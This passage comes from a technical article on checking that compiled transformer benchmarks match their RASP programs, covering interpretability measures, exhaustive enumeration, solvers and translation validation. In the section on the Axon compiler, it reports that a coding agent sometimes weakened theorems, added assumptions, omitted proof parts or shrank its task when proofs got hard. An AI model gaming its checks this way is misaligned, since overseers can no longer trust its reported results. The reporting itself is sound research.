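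A labelled circuit may also include components that the network doesn't use. This appears to be true for one of the 16 programs, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. At least one component in its labelled circuit had no effect under resample or mean ablation. The commit history on Hugging Face, which hosts the models, shows that the maintainers deleted this model at one point and changed the `frac_prevs` model, but it doesn't include reasons.

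### How a compiler error passes into the trained models

All these tests compare the trained network with the Tracr model. Gupta and colleagues generated the expected outputs by running the Tracr model on each input, and the Tracr model is also the reference for the swaps. The RASP program is not used after compilation. If Tracr compiled it wrongly, the trained network learns the wrong function and can still pass every intervention test.

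If the running-sum program from issue 11 were in the benchmark, SIIT would train the new transformer to reproduce the faulty network's wrong sums and to respond to swaps as that network does. The new transformer could reach 100% on accuracy, IIA and the strict measure. Its label would still describe a running sum, so an interpretability method that correctly found that the network multiplies the most common token by the number of tokens would receive a lower score.

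*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* takes its component descriptions for InterpBench's models from the RASP source. In a benchmark built this way, a compilation error would change the network but not the descriptions used as correct answers.

The paper describes no separate comparison of the networks with the RASP programs. The settings published by iarcuschin list accuracy, IIA and strict accuracy as validation measures, and all three use the Tracr model as the standard. The makers may have compared programs and networks at some other stage. TracrBench's own tests give some protection to the 59 programs taken from it, or at least to the generated ones. The other 26 programs lack this protection.

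One of those 26 counts how often the letter a occurs. According to the published metadata, its network has ten positions. One presumably holds the start token, so the count can go up to 9. Tracr's counting block can handle at most 9 at the default setting, so this program is at or beyond the compiler's limit. It would take a few seconds to run the RASP program and the Tracr model on nine a's and compare the results.

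*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add models to InterpBench from 30 further TracrBench candidates, using the same compilation and strict training. It then reloaded each trained network and checked whether it reproduced the source program's behaviour on new inputs. Twenty-one candidates failed this check, one didn't compile in time, and eight remained. Most of the failures probably came from training, which can fail to converge, but the check doesn't separate training failures from compiler faults. The 70% failure rate also doesn't apply to InterpBench's existing models, which had to reach nearly 100% agreement with Tracr before their release. However, comparing those models with their source programs would catch both kinds of fault, while InterpBench's own measures catch only training failures.

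A more direct remedy would be to use the RASP program as the reference for the swaps. A tester could run the program on the base input, replace one variable's values with those from the source input, and compare the result with the network's output after the matching swap. On a Tracr model, this would test mechanism agreement without relying on the compiler for the expected answer. The tester would first have to account for variables that Tracr merges when it simplifies a program, since these have no location in the weights.

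### Whether a network has only one mechanism

A network that passes every swap against the right program may also pass every swap against a different one. Méloux and colleagues showed this for the small XOR network in which they had found 85 working sub-networks. In a second experiment, they took two candidate algorithms that compute XOR through different intermediate logic gates, and searched all subsets of neurons for places that could hold the gates' values. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, each in several different places, so perfect scores on interchange interventions couldn't distinguish them.

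The same thing can happen with a benchmark's labels. The Hugging Face dataset card for the benchmark of component roles describes the two components of InterpBench's `frac_prevs` model. The first MLP is an "indicator", which detects whether each token is x, and a head in the next layer is an "aggregator", which computes the fraction. But suppose the trained MLP copied the full identity of each token, and the attention head picked out the x's itself. If the MLP's output were swapped, the head would receive the source's tokens and return the source's fractions, as the Tracr model does. The network would pass every test on that MLP. Under the benchmark's definitions, though, the MLP would be a "mapper", a component that transforms each position into something other than a yes or no. A method that correctly reported this role would be marked wrong. Nobody seems to know whether the network works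 this way, because SIIT doesn't constrain anything smaller than a whole MLP or head.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, then finding a second explanation that does both equally well is no objection. This is reasonable for someone who wants to use a network, but less helpful for someone who marks answers against a single label, unless the marking accepts every description that passes the same tests.

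Others appeal to explanatory pluralism, the view in philosophy of science that several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. "It averages an indicator for x" and "it computes the fraction of x's" are both true of `frac_prevs`, at different levels of detail. But Méloux and colleagues held the question and the kind of simplification fixed, so pluralism doesn't reconcile their two accounts of XOR. They also consider stricter criteria, and a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. Either could reduce the number of explanations that pass, though neither guarantees that only one will remain.

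Much of the ambiguity arises because researchers search for a mapping between a network and an algorithm, and the more freedom they have in the search, the less a success means. According to a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, if the mapping can take any form, practically any network counts as an implementation of the algorithm. Tracr models have the advantage of needing no search, because the compiler fixes the location and encoding of each variable before testing. SIIT has only part of this advantage, because it fixes the component in advance but leaves the encoding to training.

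In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that interpretations aren't unique and ask whether two networks share one, without having to identify it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, so they compare whole families of networks instead of single ones.

Their test makes variants of two networks that should keep each network's interpretation, for example by altering components outside the circuit. It then measures how close two networks are by how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If a network is consistently closer to its own variant than to the other network, the two networks probably work differently. If each is closer about half the time, they probably share an interpretation. The score, *congruity*, runs from 0 for networks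 that are easy to tell apart to 1 for those that are indistinguishable.

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for one task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four programs sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to make 100 variants of it, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program and low between variants of different programs. It averaged 0.43 within the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

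This is good evidence that such training preserves something of the original program beyond its outputs, since all 600 networks perform the same task. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right in detail. The 100 variants of each program were all trained against the same hard-coded transformer, so they would share any fault in it and still look alike. Their activations could also be similar for reasons largely unrelated to the algorithm, such as which layer holds which result. The gap between 0.43 and 0.01 is a reason to give explanations partial credit by family, because one that confuses two ways of sorting may still describe most of the mechanism, while one that mistakes sorting for counting is plainly wrong.

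## Proving that weights and program agree on every input

Random tests and activation swaps both leave most inputs untried. For some compiled models it is easy to try them all, because the compiler fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance, which makes the set of possible inputs finite. With $v$ tokens and lengths from 1 to $n$, there are

$$v + v^2 + \dots + v^n = \frac{v^{n+1}-v}{v-1}$$

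inputs. If the network gives the program's output on every one of them, that proves input-output agreement for the whole domain.

### Running every input

The table shows how long this would take at a million inputs per second. A graphics card could plausibly run networks this small at that speed, but Tracr's RASP interpreter is written in Python and would probably be slower, so a tester might have to rewrite the program in faster code.

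| Compiled model | Possible inputs | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal in DeepMind's README | 3 tokens, up to 5 items | 363 | under a millisecond |
| Bracket checker in RaspBugs | 4 tokens, 2 to 10 items | 1.4 million | 1.4 seconds |
| TracrBench model with 5 tokens | up to 10 items | 12 million | 12 seconds |
| TracrBench model with 10 tokens | up to 10 items | 11 billion | 3 hours |
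| ALTA's parity programs | up to 40 bits | 2.2 trillion | 25 days |
| ALTA's addition program | pairs of 50-digit numbers | about $10^{100}$ | out of reach |

Testing every input is therefore feasible for many of the small models in benchmarks. TracrBench checks 1,000 random lists per program, but with a vocabulary of five tokens it could check all of them in seconds or minutes. The main obstacle is list length. With five tokens, increasing the length from 10 items to 20 increases the running time from 12 seconds to almost four years.

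The structure of the weights can sometimes reduce the number of inputs to test. Suppose a network counts how often each token occurs, uses no causal mask, and has no component that reads the position dimensions, which anyone can confirm by looking for zeros in the weights. Reordering the input then only reorders the output, so a tester needs just one ordering of each collection of tokens. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and inputs up to ten tokens long, that leaves 184,755 inputs instead of about 11 billion.

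### Solvers and bounds

For larger domains, a checker has to reason about many inputs at once. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) defines two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* if their outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε on every input in the domain, and *top-1 equivalent* if their largest output is in the same position on every input. For compiled models, ε-equivalence suits numerical outputs, and top-1 equivalence suits categorical ones, because Tracr decodes those by picking the largest entry. Checking either kind is coNP-complete for networks with ReLU units, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

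One approach is to write the question as a formula and give it to a solver. Matrix multiplications become linear equations, and each unit $y = \mathrm{relu}(x)$ becomes a choice between $x \le 0$ with $y = 0$ and $x \ge 0$ with $y = x$. The formula also describes the program and requires its output to differ from the network's. Any solution is an input on which the program and network disagree, and if the solver proves that none exists, they agree on every input. Fifty ReLU units allow up to $2^{50}$ combinations of cases, so the solver's speed depends on how many it can rule out together.

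Another approach is to propagate bounds. The checker starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain every possible value. These ranges are usually too wide, so the checker may report a disagreement that doesn't exist. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy. If running the network on the reported input shows a false alarm, the checker splits the problem in two, for example into the cases $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$ for one ReLU unit, and computes tighter ranges for each half. It repeats this until it has settled every part or runs out of time.

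To compare two networks this way, one can join them into a single network that outputs their difference, $f - f'$, which *SimCert* (2026) calls a naive approach. Suppose one network computes $3x$ and the other $3.01x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0 to 3 and 0 to 3.01, which allow a difference of up to 3.01, but the true difference is never more than 0.01. Teuber and colleagues avoid this overestimate by also bounding the difference at every layer. On pairs of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their tool VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, and was 15 times faster at the median. On networks for handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175, although α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples.

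However, tracking differences didn't help with top-1 equivalence, and VeryDiff works best when the two networks have similar weights, such as a network and its pruned copy. A RASP program has no layers to line up with those of its compiled network, so VeryDiff would be better suited to comparing the MLPs from two compilations of the same program at different `mlp_exactness` settings.

### What current verifiers can handle

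The 2026 edition of the annual competition VNN-COMP had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in the previous edition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

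| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Input numbers | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is, because problems differ in scope. Some of the VGG16 problems ask only whether changing a single pixel of one image can change the classification. A proof about a compiled model has to cover all its inputs, however different they are. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, at least allows a problem to refer to several networks, as a question about equivalence must.

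The vision transformers are deliberately small because attention is hard to verify. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and use a simpler operation in place of layer normalisation. The problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. Many compiled models are closer in size to these transformers than to VGG16.

### Why attention is harder than ReLU

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to products of activations and to the softmax. An attention head multiplies one position's activations by another's to compute scores, then multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values it reads. A checker can split a ReLU into two linear cases, but a product of two variables isn't linear on any smaller range, so splitting reduces the error of a linear approximation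 without removing it. The softmax also makes every attention weight depend on the scores at all positions.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. Given a range for each score, it finds the smallest possible weighted average of some fixed values. The minimum occurs when the positions with low values have their highest possible scores and those with high values have their lowest. There are only $K+1$ places to draw the line between low and high values among $K$ positions, so a checker can try them all.

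In a test on small attention models that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 tokens per image and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem in representative runs, compared with 268 to 395 seconds for a branch-and-bound search.

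Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. For Tracr's heads, even the best possible bound is useless if the checker uses only the fact that each score lies between 0 and 100. Any position might then take nearly all the weight, so an average of zeros and ones can be anything from about 0 to about 1. But in a correct Tracr head each ordinary score is either 0 or 100, apart from small errors. Splitting the problem into cases by which positions the head selects therefore determines the attention weights almost exactly in each case, much as splitting at zero makes a ReLU linear in each case.

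### What a compiled model makes easier

Discreteness also helps in the MLPs. For example, Tracr's lookup table for two categorical inputs, $x$ and $y$, with three possible values each, has nine hidden units, one for each pair of values. Each unit computes $\mathrm{relu}(x_i + y_j - 1)$ and adds the result to the output dimension for that pair's answer.

A general-purpose verifier might let the six input numbers vary freely between 0 and 1. It could then report a failure at $x = y = (1/2, 1/2, 0)$, where all nine hidden units are 0 and the table returns no answer. This is a false alarm if both inputs are always one-hot. Restricting the verifier to one-hot inputs leaves only nine cases to check, and exactly one hidden unit is 1 in each case.

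The proof can also allow for small errors from earlier blocks by assuming only that each input number is within $\delta$ of its correct value of 0 or 1, with $\delta$ below 1/2.

- The unit for the correct pair is at least $1 - 2\delta$.
- Four units match the correct pair in one of its two values. Each is at most $\delta + (1 + \delta) - 1 = 2\delta$.
- The other four match in neither value and are 0, because $2\delta - 1$ is negative.

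In the worst case, the four units with one match all contribute to the same wrong answer, which receives $8\delta$. The right answer still scores higher if $1 - 2\delta > 8\delta$, so the table works for every error below 1/10. For two variables with $m$ and $k$ values, the limit is $1/(2(m+k-1))$, which is about 0.005 when both have 50 values.

This bound would have exposed the running-sum fault from issue 11. A checker trying to prove that the lookup table's inputs are nearly one-hot would fail at the attention head that averages the tokens, and the failure would show where the fault is.

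Sparse weights make such arguments short, because each block reads only a few dimensions. The arguments are also shorter when variables have few reachable values. On inputs of up to ten tokens, `frac_prevs` can take only 33 values, so checking an MLP that reads it takes 33 cases, however many inputs there are. The checker has to work out these values from the attention head instead of copying the compiler's list, which can omit fractions such as 2/3.

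Bounds that treat blocks separately can still become too loose. With three-by-three tables, the worst-case error grows tenfold at every table, so an initial error of $10^{-7}$ could reach the limit of 1/10 after six tables in a row. Ranges for single variables also allow combinations that never occur, such as a fraction of 1/2 at the first position. Both effects cause false alarms but cannot make a faulty network pass.

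### Proofs about C-RASP programs

Some proofs cover only the program, not the network. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, verify programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP that counts positions and compares the counts. A C-RASP program accepts or rejects a sequence. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, it counts the opening and closing brackets so far and checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end.

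Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes "the previous count, plus 1 if the current symbol matches". To compare two programs, they give both the same input stream and use Kind2, a tool that checks properties of Lustre programs, to check whether both always accept the same sequences. If not, Kind2 returns a sequence on which they differ. The sequences have no maximum length, so Kind2 can't check them one by one and needs a proof that covers all lengths, such as induction over positions.

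In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used these checks to search for smaller programs equivalent to a given one. They succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit, and the checks took up 10 to 91 seconds of that time. No tool can succeed in every case, because it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program recognises even a trivial language.

For a benchmark, such a proof could show that a rewritten program does the same thing as the original, or that a program performs its intended task, provided someone has specified that task in the same language. It would work for a bracket checker but not for sorting or reversing a list, because those tasks output a new sequence.

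The work of Jiang and colleagues does not cover weights, because they search for programs directly from examples, without a transformer at any stage. Someone could prove a bracket-counting program correct for sequences of any length and then compile an equivalent RASP program with Tracr. The compiled network could still fail on a sequence with more than nine opening brackets if the steps in its counting block were too shallow.

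### From trained weights back to a program

Translating a network into a program, rather than a program into a network, can produce a match by construction. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, define a RASP dialect, D-RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer, including the softmax. They prove that any GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, as long as its layer normalisation acts as a linear operation. The program's variables also determine the contents of the residual stream at every layer.

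The exact program follows every path through the network, so its size grows exponentially with depth. For networks that find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a network with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for one with four layers. Huang and colleagues then cut both programs to three lines by dropping every part whose removal had little effect and replacing learned matrices with simple standard ones where they could.

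This second step comes without a proof. Huang and colleagues compare the short program with the network on random inputs of up to 150 tokens and count the decompilation as successful if the two make the same predictions on at least 90% of them. By this standard, they decompiled networks for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the networks generalised to inputs longer than those in training, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. Decompilation failed for every network that did not generalise in this way.

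Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, trained transformers of a special design and extracted Python programs from them. They, too, checked the result on test data. The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, after rounding, but only 0.98 on balanced brackets and 0.67 on division by three. For XOR of the last two bits, the extracted code simplifies to

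$$x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

Checking four cases proves that this formula computes XOR. The formula only approximates the network, because the extraction fits formulas to the network's activations and the simplification rounds their coefficients.

Huang and colleagues' exact translation step could be more useful for compiled models than for trained ones. Tracr's networks have no layer normalisation, so the theorem's most restrictive condition does not arise, and in principle the translation should work for those with a causal mask. It would produce a D-RASP program that restates the weights, and a checker could then compare that program with the original RASP source. The two programs would still have to be proved equivalent, but both would have named variables.

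### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round them, which can change the answer, so a proof may not hold for the network as it is actually run. For example, given the input 3, 2, 3, the program for the faulty running-sum network returns 5 at the second position. The network's attention head there puts half its weight on the first 3, half on the 2, and about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ on the last 3, which it is not supposed to read. In exact arithmetic, this tiny weight makes the entry for 3 slightly larger than the entry for 2, so the network returns 3 × 2 = 6. In 32-bit arithmetic, its contribution is lost to rounding and the entries tie, so the network returns 2 × 2 = 4.

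The 2026 rules of VNN-COMP deal with the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Now the input has to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output meets its conditions only within $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the organisers' run also has rounding errors.

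Some methods narrow the gap. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The compiled layers of LM² avoid the problem by using only small whole numbers. Exhaustive enumeration also accounts for rounding, since it runs the real network, but its result holds only for the software and hardware used. The shortcut of testing one ordering of each collection of tokens doesn't account for rounding in the other orderings, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

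When a model is moved to another library, the same weights run in different code, which may not compute the same outputs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, which compares two implementations by rewriting parts of one into parts of the other. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that developers confirmed. A solver proves some of its rewriting rules, but Emerge checks the rule for a fused attention operation only by random tests, so a verdict of "equivalent" can depend partly on random tests rather than proof. A similar comparison could help check TracrBench's PyTorch versions of Tracr models.

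### Equal outputs and the mechanism

Apart from the C-RASP proofs, these results hold only up to a fixed maximum length, so a proof for ten items does not cover the same program compiled for eleven. This matters little for a benchmark that stays within the limit. A more serious problem is that a network can pass even a full enumeration without mechanism agreement, as the altered `frac_prevs` network that bypasses `is_x` would.

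A checker can include the mechanism in the proof by treating intermediate variables as extra outputs and proving that the network responds to interchange interventions as the program does. For the smallest models, enumeration can also prove this. The list-reversing network has 66,429 ordered pairs of inputs of equal length, so a tester could run every swap of a given variable in a fraction of a second. With five tokens and up to ten items, there are about $10^{14}$ such pairs, and testing them at a million per second would take three years.

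## Certifying each compilation by translation validation

Running every swap of every variable in a large compiled model is infeasible, but a checker can instead use the compiler's record of where it put each variable. It can go through the network one layer at a time and confirm that each layer produces correct values when given correct values. This is a form of translation validation, which checks a single compilation without establishing that the compiler is correct in general.

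*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) introduced the idea as an alternative to proving compilers correct. Such proofs are very difficult, and having to redo them after every revision discourages people from improving the compiler. In their method, an analyser compares the source program with the compiled one after each compilation. If the two match, the analyser writes a proof, and if not, it looks for an execution in which they behave differently. A much smaller program then checks the proof. A faulty analyser may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a bad compilation accepted, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Pnueli and colleagues wanted this checker to be so simple that people could almost verify it by reading it.

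Translation validation has been tried on a compiler that turns SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. The C code runs in a loop, and partway through an iteration its variables can hold values that correspond to nothing in the SIGNAL program. The two programs were therefore compared at one fixed point in each iteration. In a transformer, the end of each layer is a natural place for the comparison.

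### Simulation relations

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to the C compiler GCC. The method centers on a *simulation relation*, a list of matching points in the source and compiled programs, with equations relating their variables at each pair. To check the relation, one assumes that the equations hold at one pair, follows both programs to the next pair, and shows that the equations there hold too.

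Necula's example is a loop that stores the number $g \times i + 3$ in an array for $i = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. The compiler gets rid of the multiplication. It keeps a running value $r$, which starts at 3, and adds $g$ in every round. The relation for the loop includes the equation $r = g\,i + 3$, which is true at the start, when $i = 0$ and $r = 3$. After one more round, $i$ has become $i + 1$ and $r$ has become

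$$r + g = (g\,i + 3) + g = g\,(i+1) + 3,$$

so the equation holds again. This one line of algebra covers any number of rounds.

It also depends on the assumption that writing to the array never overwrites $g$. Necula points out that an out-of-bounds index could violate it. The validator has to make this assumption because GCC does. It can't detect a fault that comes from an assumption they share.

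Necula's validator worked out the relations without help from GCC. It checked GCC's optimisations while GCC compiled itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). The validator has about 10,500 lines of code, similar to a single GCC pass, and checking a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. When GCC compiled itself, the share of equations the validator could not prove ranged from 0.01% for instruction scheduling to 3.5% for an optimisation that removes repeated calculations.

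The validator raised alarms for both known bugs in an older version of GCC, one in register allocation and one in loop unrolling. But the loop-unrolling alarm came with three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines. Two bugs are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Necula considered the false alarms a barrier to practical use. They arose mostly because the validator had to infer what the compiler had changed. A compiler that recorded its changes would make this inference unnecessary. Tracr already comes close, since its intermediate language names every dimension of the residual stream.

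### CompCert, a compiler proved correct once

The best-known compiler with a full proof is CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into code for PowerPC processors in 14 passes. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, compares the two approaches in a way that makes it easy to see what each guarantees. Write $S \approx C$ if the compiled code $C$ preserves the behaviour of the source program $S$. A verified compiler comes with a proof that, for all $S$ and $C$,

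$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx C.$$

A verified validator comes with a proof that

$$\mathrm{Validate}(S, C) = \mathrm{true} \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx C.$$

An unverified compiler whose output must pass a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. Leroy recommends this combination when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler, and CompCert's developers used it for some of the harder optimisations.

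Both statements also hold for a tool that rejects every program, so neither implies that the tool is useful. CompCert's guarantee excludes source programs that perform an undefined operation, such as reading beyond the end of an array. The proof Leroy described did not cover the parser, assembler or linker. A guarantee for Tracr would have similar limits, and someone would have to decide whether it covers `None` values.

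### Axon: proofs, certificates and tests in one compiler

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that combines both approaches. Axon translates a small language inspired by Fortran into assembly code for ARM processors. The coding agent Claude Code wrote all of it in Lean in 34 days, under Rinard's supervision. Lean is a programming language that also checks proofs, and of Axon's about 38,000 lines, 31,000 state and prove theorems.

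The basic path from source to assembly code has a proof that covers all programs, but the optimisations don't. Each optimisation outputs a changed program and a *certificate*, which lists equations that should hold between the old program and the new one. A checker, itself proved correct, accepts or rejects the certificate. If the certificate is rejected, Axon discards the optimisation and continues with the old program.

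Rinard gives examples of the faults that each technique exposed:

| Technique | Fault |
|---|---|
| Testing | The code for remainders overwrote a number before using it |
| Testing | The check for array bounds tested a register that didn't hold the result |
| Testing | The compiler stored values in x18, a register reserved by the operating system |
| Certificates | An optimisation assumed that a variable set to a constant somewhere in a loop always has that value there |
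| Certificates | After removing an unused assignment, an optimisation still listed its result as a fact |
| Proof | The compiler produced no code for copying a floating-point number from memory to a register |
| Proof | The compiler overlooked variables that occur only in true/false expressions |
| Proof | Two variables of different types could end up in the same register |

The proofs exposed rare cases that ordinary tests could easily have missed, but it was a test that exposed a fault involving register x18. ARM hardware lets any program use x18, but macOS reserves it. Axon's model of the machine describes the hardware and not the operating system, so a program that uses x18 is correct according to the model, and a proof could have succeeded. The test exposed the fault because the program's output differed from that of a reference version. Rinard then added a separate check that rules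 out x18 and two other reserved registers.

Certificates can make a faulty optimisation safe to use. The loop optimisation in the table relies on an assumption that is wrong in general but right for loops that assign at most one constant to each variable. The checker accepts the optimisation for those loops and rejects it for others, so Axon could use it safely before anyone corrected it. Similarly, a benchmark could keep using a compiler with known faults if something reliably separated the good compilations from the bad ones.

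Axon's theorems also depend on parts without proofs, including the definition of the source language (about 200 lines), the model of the machine (500), the parser (650) and the code that prints the assembly text (580). Rinard looked through these parts and found them plausible but did not audit them rigorously. Lean can't reason directly about floating-point hardware, so Axon assumes that the language and the machine do arithmetic the same way. One assumption is slightly false, because a combined multiply-and-add instruction rounds twice in Axon's model but only once on the processor.

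The agent is another source of risk, because when a proof became difficult, it sometimes weakened the theorem, added an assumption or left out part of the proof. Lean marks unfinished proofs, but it can't detect when a true theorem is too weak. Somebody therefore has to read the theorem statements, though not necessarily the proofs.

### The cost of certificates and of proofs

In the companion study *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had the agent build the same three optimisations twice, once with certificates and once with full proofs. The table gives the time the agent was active.

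| Optimisation | With certificates | With a proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing code that never runs | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes | 19.9 |
| Also removing assignments that nothing reads | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes | 7.6 |
| Replacing variables with known constants | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | 8.3 |

The certificate versions also required changes to the checker and its proof, and including that work lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3. The ratios still leave out the work of building the checker, which in Axon took about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof. Certificates therefore save the most work when many optimisations share one checker. The figures come from one supervisor, one agent and one compiler, so they are a rough guide at best.

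The need for proofs also led the agent to choose slower algorithms, which were easier to reason about, and to try repeatedly to shrink the task. For example, its first proved version of the dead-code optimisation replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instead of removing them. Certificates, by contrast, add time to every compilation. For the constant optimisation on one of the smallest test programs, the certificate version took almost three times as long as the proved version, nearly all of it for checking. On the largest program, the proved version took almost ten times as long as the certificate version, even though it had nothing to check.

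The argument about revisions no longer applies to Tracr, because its repository is read-only. But Tracr cannot be proved correct as it stands, because the reported faults are real. Someone would first have to repair the compiler, and the proof would then cover only models from the repaired version. A validator, by contrast, could check the models already in benchmarks.

### A validator for Tracr

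Tracr has no such tool, since its built-in validator checks the program and not the weights. Jiang and colleagues verify programs without any weights, and Chawla and Dhiman's range calculation for LM² covers only one kind of network. A validator for Tracr therefore appears to be only a possible design, with no results to report, but its main parts follow from how the compiler is built.

For each variable $v$, the label gives a set of dimensions $D_v$ and an encoding $e_v$. The encoding turns a value into a vector, which is one-hot for a categorical variable and a single number for a numerical one. Let $h_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after some layer, and $v_i$ the value that the program computes for that position. The simulation relation requires

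$$\big|\,h_i[D_v] - e_v(v_i)\,\big| \le \varepsilon_v$$

in every dimension of $D_v$, at every position, and for every variable computed so far. The number $\varepsilon_v$ is the error that the certificate allows for this variable.

The checker has to establish three things:

- **Start:** the input embedding stores `tokens` and `indices` correctly.
- **Layers:** if the relation holds before a layer, it also holds after it, both for the new variables and for the old ones.
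- **Output:** the decoder turns every vector within $\varepsilon_v$ of a value's encoding into that value. For one-hot vectors, this requires $\varepsilon_v$ to be below 1/2.

Pnueli and colleagues use a rule of the same form: the correspondence must hold at the start, still hold after every step, and preserve the observable variables. If the checker establishes all three, the relation holds for every input within the chosen vocabulary and length. The certificate also needs an entry for the start token, whose position must never contain anything except its own marker and the constant 1.

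For `frac_prevs` with the vocabulary a, b, c and x, this takes little work. The MLP that computes `is_x` has four cases, one for each token. For the attention head, the checker computes the score of every pair of positions and confirms that it is 100 if the program selects the pair and 0 if not, with 50 for the start token. Let $\lambda$ be the total weight on positions that the head should not read, including the start token. Since `is_x` lies between 0 and 1, the error in the average is at most

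$$\varepsilon_{\text{frac\_prevs}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{is\_x}} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda \approx e^{-50} \text{ at most}.$$

If the certificate allows an error of $10^{-6}$ in `is_x`, it could allow $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in `frac_prevs` and still have room for rounding.

For inputs of up to five tokens, checking layer by layer involves 4 cases for the MLP and 25 pairs of positions, compared with 1,364 possible inputs. For up to 50 tokens, it involves 4 cases and 2,500 pairs, compared with more than $10^{30}$ possible inputs. Layer-by-layer checking can therefore handle inputs too long for enumeration to be feasible.

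### Choosing the tolerances

The error in each block's output must be small enough for the blocks that read that output, and some blocks are much more sensitive to error than others. A staircase MLP removes small errors in its input, while a chain of two-input lookup tables can multiply them.

The tolerance for an attention head depends on what the head does. If it averages two positions, an error of 0.01 in one key makes their weights clearly unequal. A head that copies from a single position still works with the same error, because a score of 99 is far above the start token's 50. A validator with one tolerance for all heads would either reject many good networks or accept some bad averages.

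The hardest conditions to check concern several positions at once. For example, a categorical aggregate may read at most one position. The program for sorting lists without repeated items meets this condition because no two tokens have the same target position. A checker that tracks only the possible values of `target_pos` cannot prove this, because those values don't rule out two positions sharing a target. The certificate would have to include the statement that no two positions hold the same target, and an argument that this follows from the input having no repeats. The checker could enumerate the cases for short lists, but a person or the compiler would have to supply a proof for long ones.

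These conditions would cause most false alarms. When a certificate is rejected in Axon, the compiler uses the unoptimised program instead, and the only loss is some speed. Tracr has no alternative program to use, so the benchmark's makers would have to investigate the model or leave it out. That is manageable for a benchmark of fewer than a hundred compiled models.

### Where the running sum fails

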